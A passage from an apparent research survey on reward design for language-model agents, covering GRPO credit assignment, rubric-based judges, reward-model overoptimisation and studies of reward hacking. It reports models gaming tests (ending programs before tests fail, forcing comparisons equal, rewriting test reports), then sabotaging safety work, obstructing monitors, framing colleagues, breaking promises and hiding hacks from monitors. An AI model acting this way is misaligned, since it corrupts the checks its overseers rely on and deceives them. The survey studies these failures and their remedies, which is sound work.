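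In one example, six rollouts receive rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share the same opening tokens. GRPO gives those three rollouts advantages of +1.55, −1.11 and −1.11. The shared tokens receive all three advantages, which add up to −0.66. This is the same as giving the opening an advantage of −0.22 three times, which is the advantage a step with an average outcome of 0.33 should get when the group's mean is 0.42.

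The example also shows a drawback, since the opening of the group's best rollout is penalised. Sullivan and Koller propose dividing the update for shared tokens by the number of rollouts that share them. In mathematics tests with two small models, this change beat ordinary GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons.

This implicit reward can't be gamed separately from the outcome reward, because it is only an average of outcomes. An agent that fools the final check will still get credit for every step that led there. The implicit reward also can't distinguish good steps from bad ones once a rollout has diverged from all the others. In the mathematics experiments, nearly every group contained some shared opening, but after the last shared token, all the remaining tokens in a rollout receive the same advantage.

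Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ProAS*, built a graph of the states and actions found in successful rollouts, leaving out errors and pointless loops. They called an action unreasonable if it matched no step in the graph. About 40 per cent of the actions in a small model's successful GRPO rollouts on ALFWorld and WebShop were unreasonable, and training reinforced them all. Some of these may have been sensible actions missing from the graph. The researchers also inserted four unreasonable steps into the history of one ALFWorld rollout, without changing the actual state of the room, and the success rate over 50 continuations fell from 82 to 58 per cent.

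## Experiments with language-model agents: grading whole tasks with learned judges

For many tasks, no program can grade the finished work. Medical advice and research reports have no single correct answer to compare with. Code usually comes with tests, but code that passes them can still be badly written, and passing doesn't show how the agent produced it.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* that test results, like other outcome rewards, do not penalize a software agent for mistakes it later corrects and give it no credit for a near miss. Developers therefore also grade work with learned judges, which are either reward models trained on comparisons or language models prompted with a rubric.

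### From a rubric to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical recipe. Each task has its own list of criteria with weights, positive for things the work should contain and negative for things it should not. For each criterion, the judge answers yes or no. The reward is the share of the total weight that the work earns, and a negative criterion earns its weight when the answer is no:

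R = (weights of positive criteria met + sizes of negative weights avoided) / (sum of the sizes of all weights)

Here is an invented rubric for a code change that should stop an online shop from charging customers twice.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's answer | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change removes the cause of the double charge | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| A new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code | 3 | No | 0 |
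| A note explains the change | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| The change deletes or weakens an existing test | −3 | No | 3 |

The reward passed to GRPO is 9/12, or 0.75. An attempt that also added the new test would earn 1, and one that fixed the bug but deleted an old test would earn 0.5.

Some judges, such as the one in *DEEPRUBRIC*, give graded scores instead of a yes or no. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) grades a tool-using agent's whole rollout in four categories: whether it completed the task, chose suitable tools, relied on what the tools returned and set the tools' parameters correctly. Completing the task has the largest weight.

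*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the technical report on a compact language model, describes rubrics for agents that search, write code and use other tools. The rubrics score single turns, for example on the accuracy of a tool call and the information it adds, and penalise recurring errors. The developers trained only on fairly easy tasks with short rollouts, because a model of this size trained more stably and improved more on these than on long or hard ones.

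### Gold and proxy reward models

Before rubrics became common, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is heavily optimised against a learned score, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking the true quality of the model's answers throughout optimisation would have required too many human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

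They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. Both times, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

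R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α sets the size of the gain and β how fast it erodes. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers, and by d = 4 the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well.

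Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

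They explain the curves by two kinds of error. If the proxy score differed from the gold score only by well-behaved random noise, picking high proxy scores would partly mean picking lucky noise, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. They attribute the fall to a second kind of error, which arises when optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, such as far longer ones. Error-regret mismatch, described earlier, is the theoretical version of this problem.

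*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used the model's win rate in comparisons judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues had found no neat formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

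√min(log M, K)

Letting the policy move further from the original therefore helps only until K reaches about log M. After that, further improvement requires more data, and the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, which raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. The formula explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold scores, although log M without the square root fitted almost as well in some cases. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so the result still needs testing with policies that change during training.

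### A rubric for software agents

Huang and colleagues used a rubric to choose which rollouts a software agent should imitate. Their judge is a "generative reward model", a language model that writes an assessment before it gives its verdict. They used an existing reasoning model, seed-1.6-thinking, and did not train it on software-agent tasks. Its prompt contained the task, the agent's history so far, the correct code change and four equally weighted criteria:

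- following a sensible workflow, such as running the existing tests and reproducing the bug before editing
- gaining useful information
- using earlier findings to plan the next steps
- avoiding errors and repetition.

In one version, the agent proposes three or five next actions, the judge scores each from 0 to 4 on every criterion, and the agent carries out only the best. In another, the judge compares alternative stretches of five or seven turns, including their results. A rollout enters the training data only if it passes the tests. The agent, a model with 36 billion parameters, then learns to imitate 500 such rollouts. The rubric shapes the training data, but its scores never serve as a reward in reinforcement learning.

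The table shows results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the software benchmark mentioned earlier. Avoidable errors include opening files that don't exist and trying to replace text that isn't there.

| How the training rollouts were chosen | Tasks solved | Rollouts that ran tests | Rollouts with an avoidable error | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.0% | 76.6% | – | – |
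| Tests only | 36.6% | 81.7% | 32.7% | 35.2 |
| Tests, and judge choosing from 3 actions | 39.3% | 86.9% | 31.3% | 34.3 |
| Tests, and judge choosing from 5 actions | 42.6% | 87.8% | 27.8% | 32.0 |
| Tests, and judge choosing from 3 stretches of 7 turns | 40.2% | 89.6% | 28.2% | 33.8 |
| Tests, and judge choosing from 3 stretches of 5 turns | 40.5% | 87.1% | 27.4% | 33.8 |

All four versions with the judge did better than tests alone. The largest difference was 6 percentage points, which with 500 tasks is about two standard errors, not counting variation between training runs. Huang and colleagues also started from a stronger agent that solved 48.0 per cent of the tasks. Training on rollouts chosen by tests alone lowered this to 46.8 per cent, while adding the judge raised it to 50.6 per cent. The judge itself solves only 43 per cent, so it may be able to help an agent that is better at the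 task than it is, but these differences are small enough to be chance.

The judge's prompt also included the correct code change, which makes progress much easier to recognise, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of this information from the rubric's. The other improvements are in working habits that are explicit criteria in the rubric. It remains unknown whether the finished code was better written, since neither these improvements nor the tests show that.

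### What happens when the rubric is the reward

In this experiment, the agent could not exploit the judge for long, because the tests filtered every rollout and the researchers collected the data before training. Reinforcement learning on a rubric score lacks both protections. Two studies from 2026 used independent graders to measure the consequences, although their models were not agents and answered medical and science questions in a single reply.

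Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers on the same rubrics but was not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92 per cent of both.

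Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria for which all three panel members rejected the credit. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise.

The two judges made similar mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In a third of all cases, a criterion asked for two things and the judge gave credit for one. In others, it accepted a claim that the answer only implied, or one on roughly the right topic.

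A better judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from the original model with answers from the one trained on medical questions with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

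The rubrics probably encouraged this. Criteria that reward an answer for including particular content accounted for 90.2 per cent of their weight, and only 8.6 per cent went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. Listing facts that an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way in which it could be misleading or bloated. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the researchers did not train on rubrics with a different balance.

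Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall as Gao and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they graded the model on separate benchmarks with both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent by step 600. By then the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all reached the length limit.

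### Remedies and their measured effects

Replacing the weak judge with the strong one had the clearest effect. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, it reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 points in science.

**Changing the criteria during training.** Yang, Guo and colleagues randomly left out some criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all answers to a question so that their scores remained comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening with a tidy list to look well organised, then doesn't always earn a reward. The table gives the stronger judge's percentage scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

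| Criteria left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The method slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have produced a better model than training to the end with half the criteria left out, but the training judge's score doesn't show when that peak occurs.

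**When to stop training.** Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

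**Retraining the judge on new outputs.** The formula for reinforcement learning predicts what retraining could achieve. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold score rises by

βd log k

This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the stages' distances add up. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining with small models over four rounds, mostly with eight runs per method. In each round, the researchers used a gold model to compare new answers from the latest policy, trained a new reward model, and then optimised the policy against it.

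After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When each round restarted from the original policy, the score stayed above zero at those divergences by the fourth round. Restarting was the most reliable choice because a policy that had already over-optimised often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

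Wolf and colleagues kept the reward model fixed while training the policy. Updating both together would keep the judge closer to the policy's latest outputs, but none of these experiments did this. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

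*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combined the scores of several reward models in the set-up of Gao and colleagues. According to Wolf and colleagues, simply averaging the scores brought limited improvement there. In their own experiments, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the newest one when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, using either the average or the lowest score came close to the results from pooling all the comparisons. Combining models doesn't help when they all share a mistake, as Choudhury's step-scoring models did.

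Both rubric studies used yes-or-no criteria throughout, so such criteria alone do not prevent over-optimisation. Neither study compared them with graded scores. Splitting criteria that combine two requirements might remove a common mistake, but it would not help with what the rubric omits.

Simple criteria can also stop distinguishing between responses. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the judge gave high scores to responses that merely claimed to be correct. After 600 steps of one training run, all eight responses received full marks in 41.2 per cent of groups, so GRPO had no score differences to learn from in those groups. The researchers then regraded the responses with a prompt that required the judge to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

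### When the "true" score comes from a model

All these experiments used a second model's score as a stand-in for real quality. Gao and colleagues point out that their design leaves out any mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people want. If both the gold and the proxy model overrate a confident tone, a policy that learns to sound more confident without becoming more accurate would raise both scores, and this would be counted as progress. This is a realistic concern because reward models tend to resemble each other, and the ones here all had the same architecture.

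The gold score could also fall in error, because optimisation produces unusual text that the gold model may misjudge. Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that a constant bias in their stronger judge could not make its score fall while the other judge's rises, but they acknowledge that errors that change along with the policy could. The headings and placeholder lists are better evidence that the answers got worse, because anyone can see them.

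Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed with human experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other. But agreement on single criteria doesn't settle how to judge a whole answer. When the researchers took the rubric away, the same three models reversed their preference, so the "true" score depended on the question they were asked.

Some experiments have no independent grader. In *MatrixReward* (2026), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B both supplies the reward in training and grades the results on four benchmarks, so a higher score could mean better answers or just answers that suit that model better. People could help to tell which by comparing answers from the start, peak and end of a training run, which would take far fewer judgements than training on human feedback. They would also need a way to check what they were grading, since people approved of the robot hand that only appeared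 to grasp its object.

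## Experiments on what agents learn from rewarded shortcuts

The experiments so far measured how a flawed reward affects an agent's work on the task itself. A model that earns reward by cheating on coding tests may learn only a trick that works on those tests, or it may learn a broader tendency, such as putting a high score above what its users want. Developers can remove the trick by repairing the tests, but a broader tendency could also affect the model's behavior on other tasks, where nobody thought to check for it.

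In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to imitate insecure code written without any warning to the user, and the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Reinforcement learning could have the same effect without any bad examples, because a model can discover the bad behaviour by itself and earn reward for it.

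### Anthropic's experiment

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a case in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the experiment's three training stages. The model first read synthetic documents, such as invented articles and blog posts, that described ways to cheat on coding tests. It then trained briefly to imitate coding transcripts, in preparation for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used coding tasks from Anthropic's own training environments, where the model could pass the tests by cheating. One hack ended the program before any test could fail, another made every comparison come out as equal, and another rewrote the test report. In a second version, the model learned about the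 hacks from its prompt instead of from documents.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model began to misbehave in other ways at about the same point in training as it learned to hack. It tried to sabotage safety work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its trainers' aims. The timing suggests that learning to hack caused the change, since the documents alone had not made the model misbehave.

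Three remedies worked. The first was to prevent the hacking itself, for example with a penalty based on accurate detection. The second was to make the model's safety training more varied. The third, known as inoculation prompting, was to add a sentence to the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable. With that sentence, the model hacked as before but did not become broadly misaligned.

This last result suggests that the effect depends on how the model interprets the hacking as well as on the hacking itself. Golechha and colleagues propose that training a model to do bad things teaches it that it is a bad model. Text written by people presumably links cheating with other bad conduct, so a model that learns to cheat shifts towards a character that would engage in that conduct too. If the prompt permits the hack, using it no longer implies a bad character.

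### Mixed results in open models

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had no access to Anthropic's model or environments, so they rebuilt the experiment with open ones. They used OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and gpt-oss (20 and 120 billion). The tasks were competition programming problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed to solve in one try. In one version, the prompt described the three hacks and included an instruction not to use them. In the other, they first trained the model on roughly 70,000 synthetic documents about the hacks, and the prompt didn't mention the hacks.

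With the prompt, all four models learned to hack under most settings. With the documents, the two OLMo models learned to hack, but the two gpt-oss models didn't. The table shows how often, in per cent, some of the models that learned to hack misbehaved afterwards. In the last two tests, the model has a chance to obstruct a planned monitoring system or to frame a human colleague for its own benefit. The prompt rows come from the runs with the most serious misbehaviour.

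| Model and source of knowledge | General questions | Questions about alignment | Obstructing a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, prompt | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 |
| OLMo 32B, prompt | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompt | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| OLMo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| OLMo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
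| OLMo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| OLMo 32B, documents, run 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The models answered nearly all direct questions acceptably, and most of the misbehaviour came from one scenario. Some of the misbehaviour didn't come from hacking. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo trained on the same tasks with the hacks disabled also drifted slightly towards misalignment, and the documents alone raised the misalignment scores of OLMo 32B and gpt-oss-120b before any reinforcement learning. OLMo 32B showed the clearest increase in misalignment over a non-hacking comparison model.

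Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more consistent effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it with GRPO on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so correct programs failed and cheating earned reward. The prompt hinted at two hacks. Their misalignment score averages ten measures, two from the monitor and colleague scenarios and eight from ratings of conversations in which another model probed for bad behaviour. The score rose as hacking began, with no such rise in runs that never learned to hack. The five hacking runs ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. These scores aren't comparable with the percentages above, because some of the ratings cover mild faults, such as doing something "disappointing or unwanted".

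Redwood Research found frequent reward hacking with almost no misalignment. It trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning alone, without documents or hints, in varied coding environments that called for many different hacks. Both models learned to hack often and also hacked in some unfamiliar environments. But their scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. The results didn't change when the models hacked despite prompts that condemned hacking in the strongest terms.

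In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning produced hardly any hacking. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole and trained Qwen 3 models on them, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Unless the prompt asked for hacks, the models learned them very slowly. The researchers then trained several models to imitate examples of 13 kinds of hack and tested them on the other 13. Without being asked to hack, gpt-oss-20b exploited about 25 per cent of the problems and Qwen 3 32B fewer than 5 per cent. When the prompt asked for hacks, both models found them in about 35 per cent of the problems, so they were about equally able to hack but differed in how readily they did it.

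*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes four test environments in which a model could gain reward by behaving safely only when the situation looked like a test, overstating how likely its answers were to be correct, copying text to score well on an automatic metric, or changing an exposed score. Models often learned these shortcuts, and the learned behavior carried over to other settings in "structured but limited ways". Ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, and in those cases a developer who tracked only performance would have missed the shortcuts. In several cases, a shortcut learned through reinforcement learning was harder to remove than one copied from another model's outputs.

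### What could explain the differences

The studies differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Study | Models | Where knowledge of the hacks came from | Hacking | Misbehaviour elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Documents or prompt | Frequent | Strong |
| Golechha and colleagues | OLMo 3, gpt-oss | Documents or prompt | Frequent in most runs | Uneven |
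| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 | Prompt, in some runs also documents | Frequent | Clear |
| Redwood Research | gpt-oss, Kimi K2.5 | The model's own attempts | Frequent | Almost none |
| EleutherAI | Qwen 3 | Indirect clues in the problems | Rare | Not reported |

One possible explanation is the models themselves. Golechha and colleagues suspect that many open models have a weaker sense of identity than Claude, or associate hacking less strongly with bad conduct. Such a model might learn to cheat without inferring anything about itself. But gpt-oss and Kimi can become broadly misaligned, as they do when trained to imitate bad examples.

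Prior knowledge could matter because documents and hints present hacking as a single named practice. A model that finds individual hacks by chance may never group them. This fits the near-zero result at Redwood Research. Jose and Stastny got a clear effect from hints in the prompt, so the documents aren't necessary.

Nobody knows whether training on a wider variety of hacks makes a model more or less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues expected more variety to cause more misalignment, because a model can memorise three hacks but would need a general habit of cheating to find dozens. Redwood's environments were more varied but produced less misalignment. This could be because a model that learns many hacks treats them as a set of techniques, while a model that repeats one hack comes to see itself as a cheater, but that explanation came after the result.

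The measures also differ. Golechha and colleagues found that Anthropic's graders had marked confused or evasive answers as misaligned, so they used a stricter grader that counts only clearly malicious behaviour. This would lower their rates relative to Anthropic's, but it can't explain the differences between their own models, because they used the same grader for all of them.

The strength of the KL penalty may also matter. OLMo models trained with a stronger penalty more often hacked while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, and they showed less misalignment elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't reason about the hack may just have memorised it, but they compared only a few runs and don't claim to have established this.

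To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train the same model several times, changing one factor at a time. The evidence so far supports only the claim that learning to hack sometimes makes a model misbehave more widely, and researchers can't yet predict when it will.

### Reward-seeking as a separate disposition

A model that hacks its reward could also learn the broader, non-malicious habit of finding out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

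Reward hacking is a behaviour, and a model can do it without seeking reward. For example, a model may learn to mark every difficult test as skipped without any idea of who is scoring it. A reward-seeking model may never hack, because it works honestly as long as it believes the grader rewards honest work. Ordinary tests cannot then distinguish it from a model that cares about what its developers want.

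The two kinds of model behave differently when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. In one example, a user asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved during training) for an odd number, while a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the user's request. But a conflict set up in the prompt is an unreliable measure, because a capable model may recognise it as a test and give the answer it predicts the testers want.

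Højmark and colleagues therefore change what the model believes. They make two copies and train each on synthetic documents about a pair of authorities, such as the grader and the users. For one copy, the documents say that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy they say the reverse. Neither set describes how AI models behave, so there is nothing to imitate. Both copies then solve the same coding tasks, and the measure is

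grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the users don't − rate of f when the users prefer f and the grader doesn't

where f is the feature in question, here the use of comprehensions. Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 20 per cent. The gap is then 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities would have a gap near zero, and one that follows users would have a negative gap.

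The documents must describe authorities whose wishes conflict. In early trials they described only one authority, and models guessed the wishes of the others from it. For example, a model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions may use them because it assumes that users like them too.

To compare results across tasks, Højmark and colleagues use log-odds instead of percentage points, because a rate already near 100 per cent can't rise much. On this scale, a rise from 90 to 99 per cent equals a rise from 50 to about 92 per cent, because both multiply the odds by 11.

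Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models with a known loyalty, training one copy of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority each time. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that copy, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

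They then measured four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding habits, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the grader was paired with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gap within pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to authorities in general. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

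The gap also appeared when the model's honesty was tested. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can't finish the work without it. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
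| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 per cent is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises for the grader. The checkpoint mostly stopped breaking them when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

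Højmark and colleagues also tested the two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack. For the use of comprehensions in short Python tasks, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Both models had shown almost no broad misalignment, but the training taught at least gpt-oss more than a set of specific shortcuts. The result covers a harmless coding habit in tasks that resemble the training, so it doesn't show how far the disposition extends.

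Part of the difficulty is that the method relies on synthetic documents. Models didn't always recall them during the tasks, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the texts favours one authority. If models fail to adopt a belief from the documents, that should shrink the gap rather than create one. Later checkpoints might absorb documents better, which alone would widen the gap, but Højmark and colleagues looked into this and found that it didn't adequately explain the rise.

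The measure also can't show why a model follows its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid being changed by further training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks.

### Permitting the shortcut

Inoculation prompting comes from two 2025 papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, one by Tan and colleagues and the other by Wichers and colleagues. Developers request or permit the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, then remove that part of the prompt after training.

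Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a model cheats on 2 per cent of tasks under an ordinary prompt and on 80 per cent under a prompt that allows cheating. If training rewards cheating under the ordinary prompt, the model has to change a great deal to reach 100 per cent. Under the permissive prompt it has to change much less, and it may link the behaviour to the permission. Tan and colleagues found signs of both effects. Wichers and colleagues note that prompts that elicit the behaviour more strongly before training tend to protect better, so developers can compare prompts before training. Many prompts elicit little of the behaviour, however. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts often failed to bring out the bad behaviour, possibly because the untrained model refused harmful requests.

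Tan and colleagues tested only imitation of examples, and the results for reinforcement learning conflict. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained with a permissive prompt still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never did. Golechha and colleagues saw no such benefit when they trained OLMo 7B with six different prompts. The highest misalignment rates in the monitor and colleague scenarios came from runs with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence against the method, because each prompt had only one run and there was little misalignment to prevent.

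A permissive prompt also makes the model learn to hack sooner, so it spends less of its training on honest solutions. And developers have to control the prompts in every later stage of training. Jose and Stastny tested whether they could avoid this by changing the model's beliefs in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find and repair faults in training environments.

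The model seemed to have adopted a favorable view of reward hacking. Its answers praised the practice, defended this view in debates and approved of its own hacks. Yet after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had not been given the documents. Its scores over four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, all above the earlier range of 0.25 to 0.36. Part of the increase was present before reinforcement learning, mostly in the monitor scenario.

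Jose and Stastny used about 19,000 documents to link reward hacking with consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Models that then learned to hack also gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that this many documents can create a new association but can't break an existing one, such as the one between cheating and bad character. The experiment used one model and one environment, and a developer could train on far more text. Even so, it shows that a model's stated views don't reliably predict how further training will change it.

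### Blocking the shortcut

Training doesn't reinforce a hack that never earns reward. *Steering RL Training* (2025) compares ways to keep hacks from being rewarded, using Qwen3-4B, a small model trained with GRPO to solve programming problems. A loophole let the model replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, it tried this on 0.09 per cent of problems. After training without safeguards, it hacked on 79 per cent, and on another 14 per cent it replaced the function even though its answer was correct.

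This happened within about 100 training steps, whereas EleutherAI's larger Qwen 3 models had barely learned to hack. The model family therefore can't fully explain EleutherAI's result. A single loophole that works on every problem is probably much easier to discover and reinforce than 26 kinds of loophole spread across the training data.

The researchers used a monitor to flag hacks, then either subtracted a penalty from the reward or left the flagged attempts out of the update, a method they call screening. With a perfect monitor, the hacking rate stayed at about 0 per cent with penalties and 0.9 per cent with screening. Models trained with either method also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, though it is unclear why. Screening probably worked slightly less well because it ignores hacks without penalising them. Correct answers that also replaced the test function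 still earned reward, so the habit of replacing it could spread.

Monitors make mistakes in real use. When the researchers made 10 per cent of the perfect monitor's labels wrong, one of three runs with penalties broke down, and hacking averaged 15 per cent. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was right 80 per cent of the time, but hacking stayed at 0 per cent with penalties based on it. Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge caught 85 to 95 per cent of the hacks but was right only about half the time during training. Penalties based on its judgements still helped, while the model learned to hack in two of three runs with screening.

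Inaccurate monitors weakened coding performance because false alarms penalise or discard honest work. The versions that used the judge lost the most performance. In the penalty run that broke down, hacking still increased reward on average, even after the penalty. Training against a monitor also risks teaching the model to hide its hacking rather than stop.

In *Steering RL Training*, inoculation prompts gave modest and erratic protection. In some runs, the model hacked little once the prompt was removed, but in others it had learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance most. These results don't contradict those of MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who measured whether the model misbehaves elsewhere, not whether it still hacks. Each method had only three runs, which varied so much that small differences between methods mean little.

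A 2026 workshop paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, uses the same model and a similar loophole, and adds medical conversations in which flattery earns part of the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalises the model for changing how it predicts the words of the prompt, without using monitors or restricting the model's answers. The idea is that a model has to change how it represents the task before it learns to cheat. On three tasks, this kept the hacking rate below 3 per cent, compared with up to 100 per cent under standard training, and accuracy was the same or better.

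### Rewarding foresight instead of results

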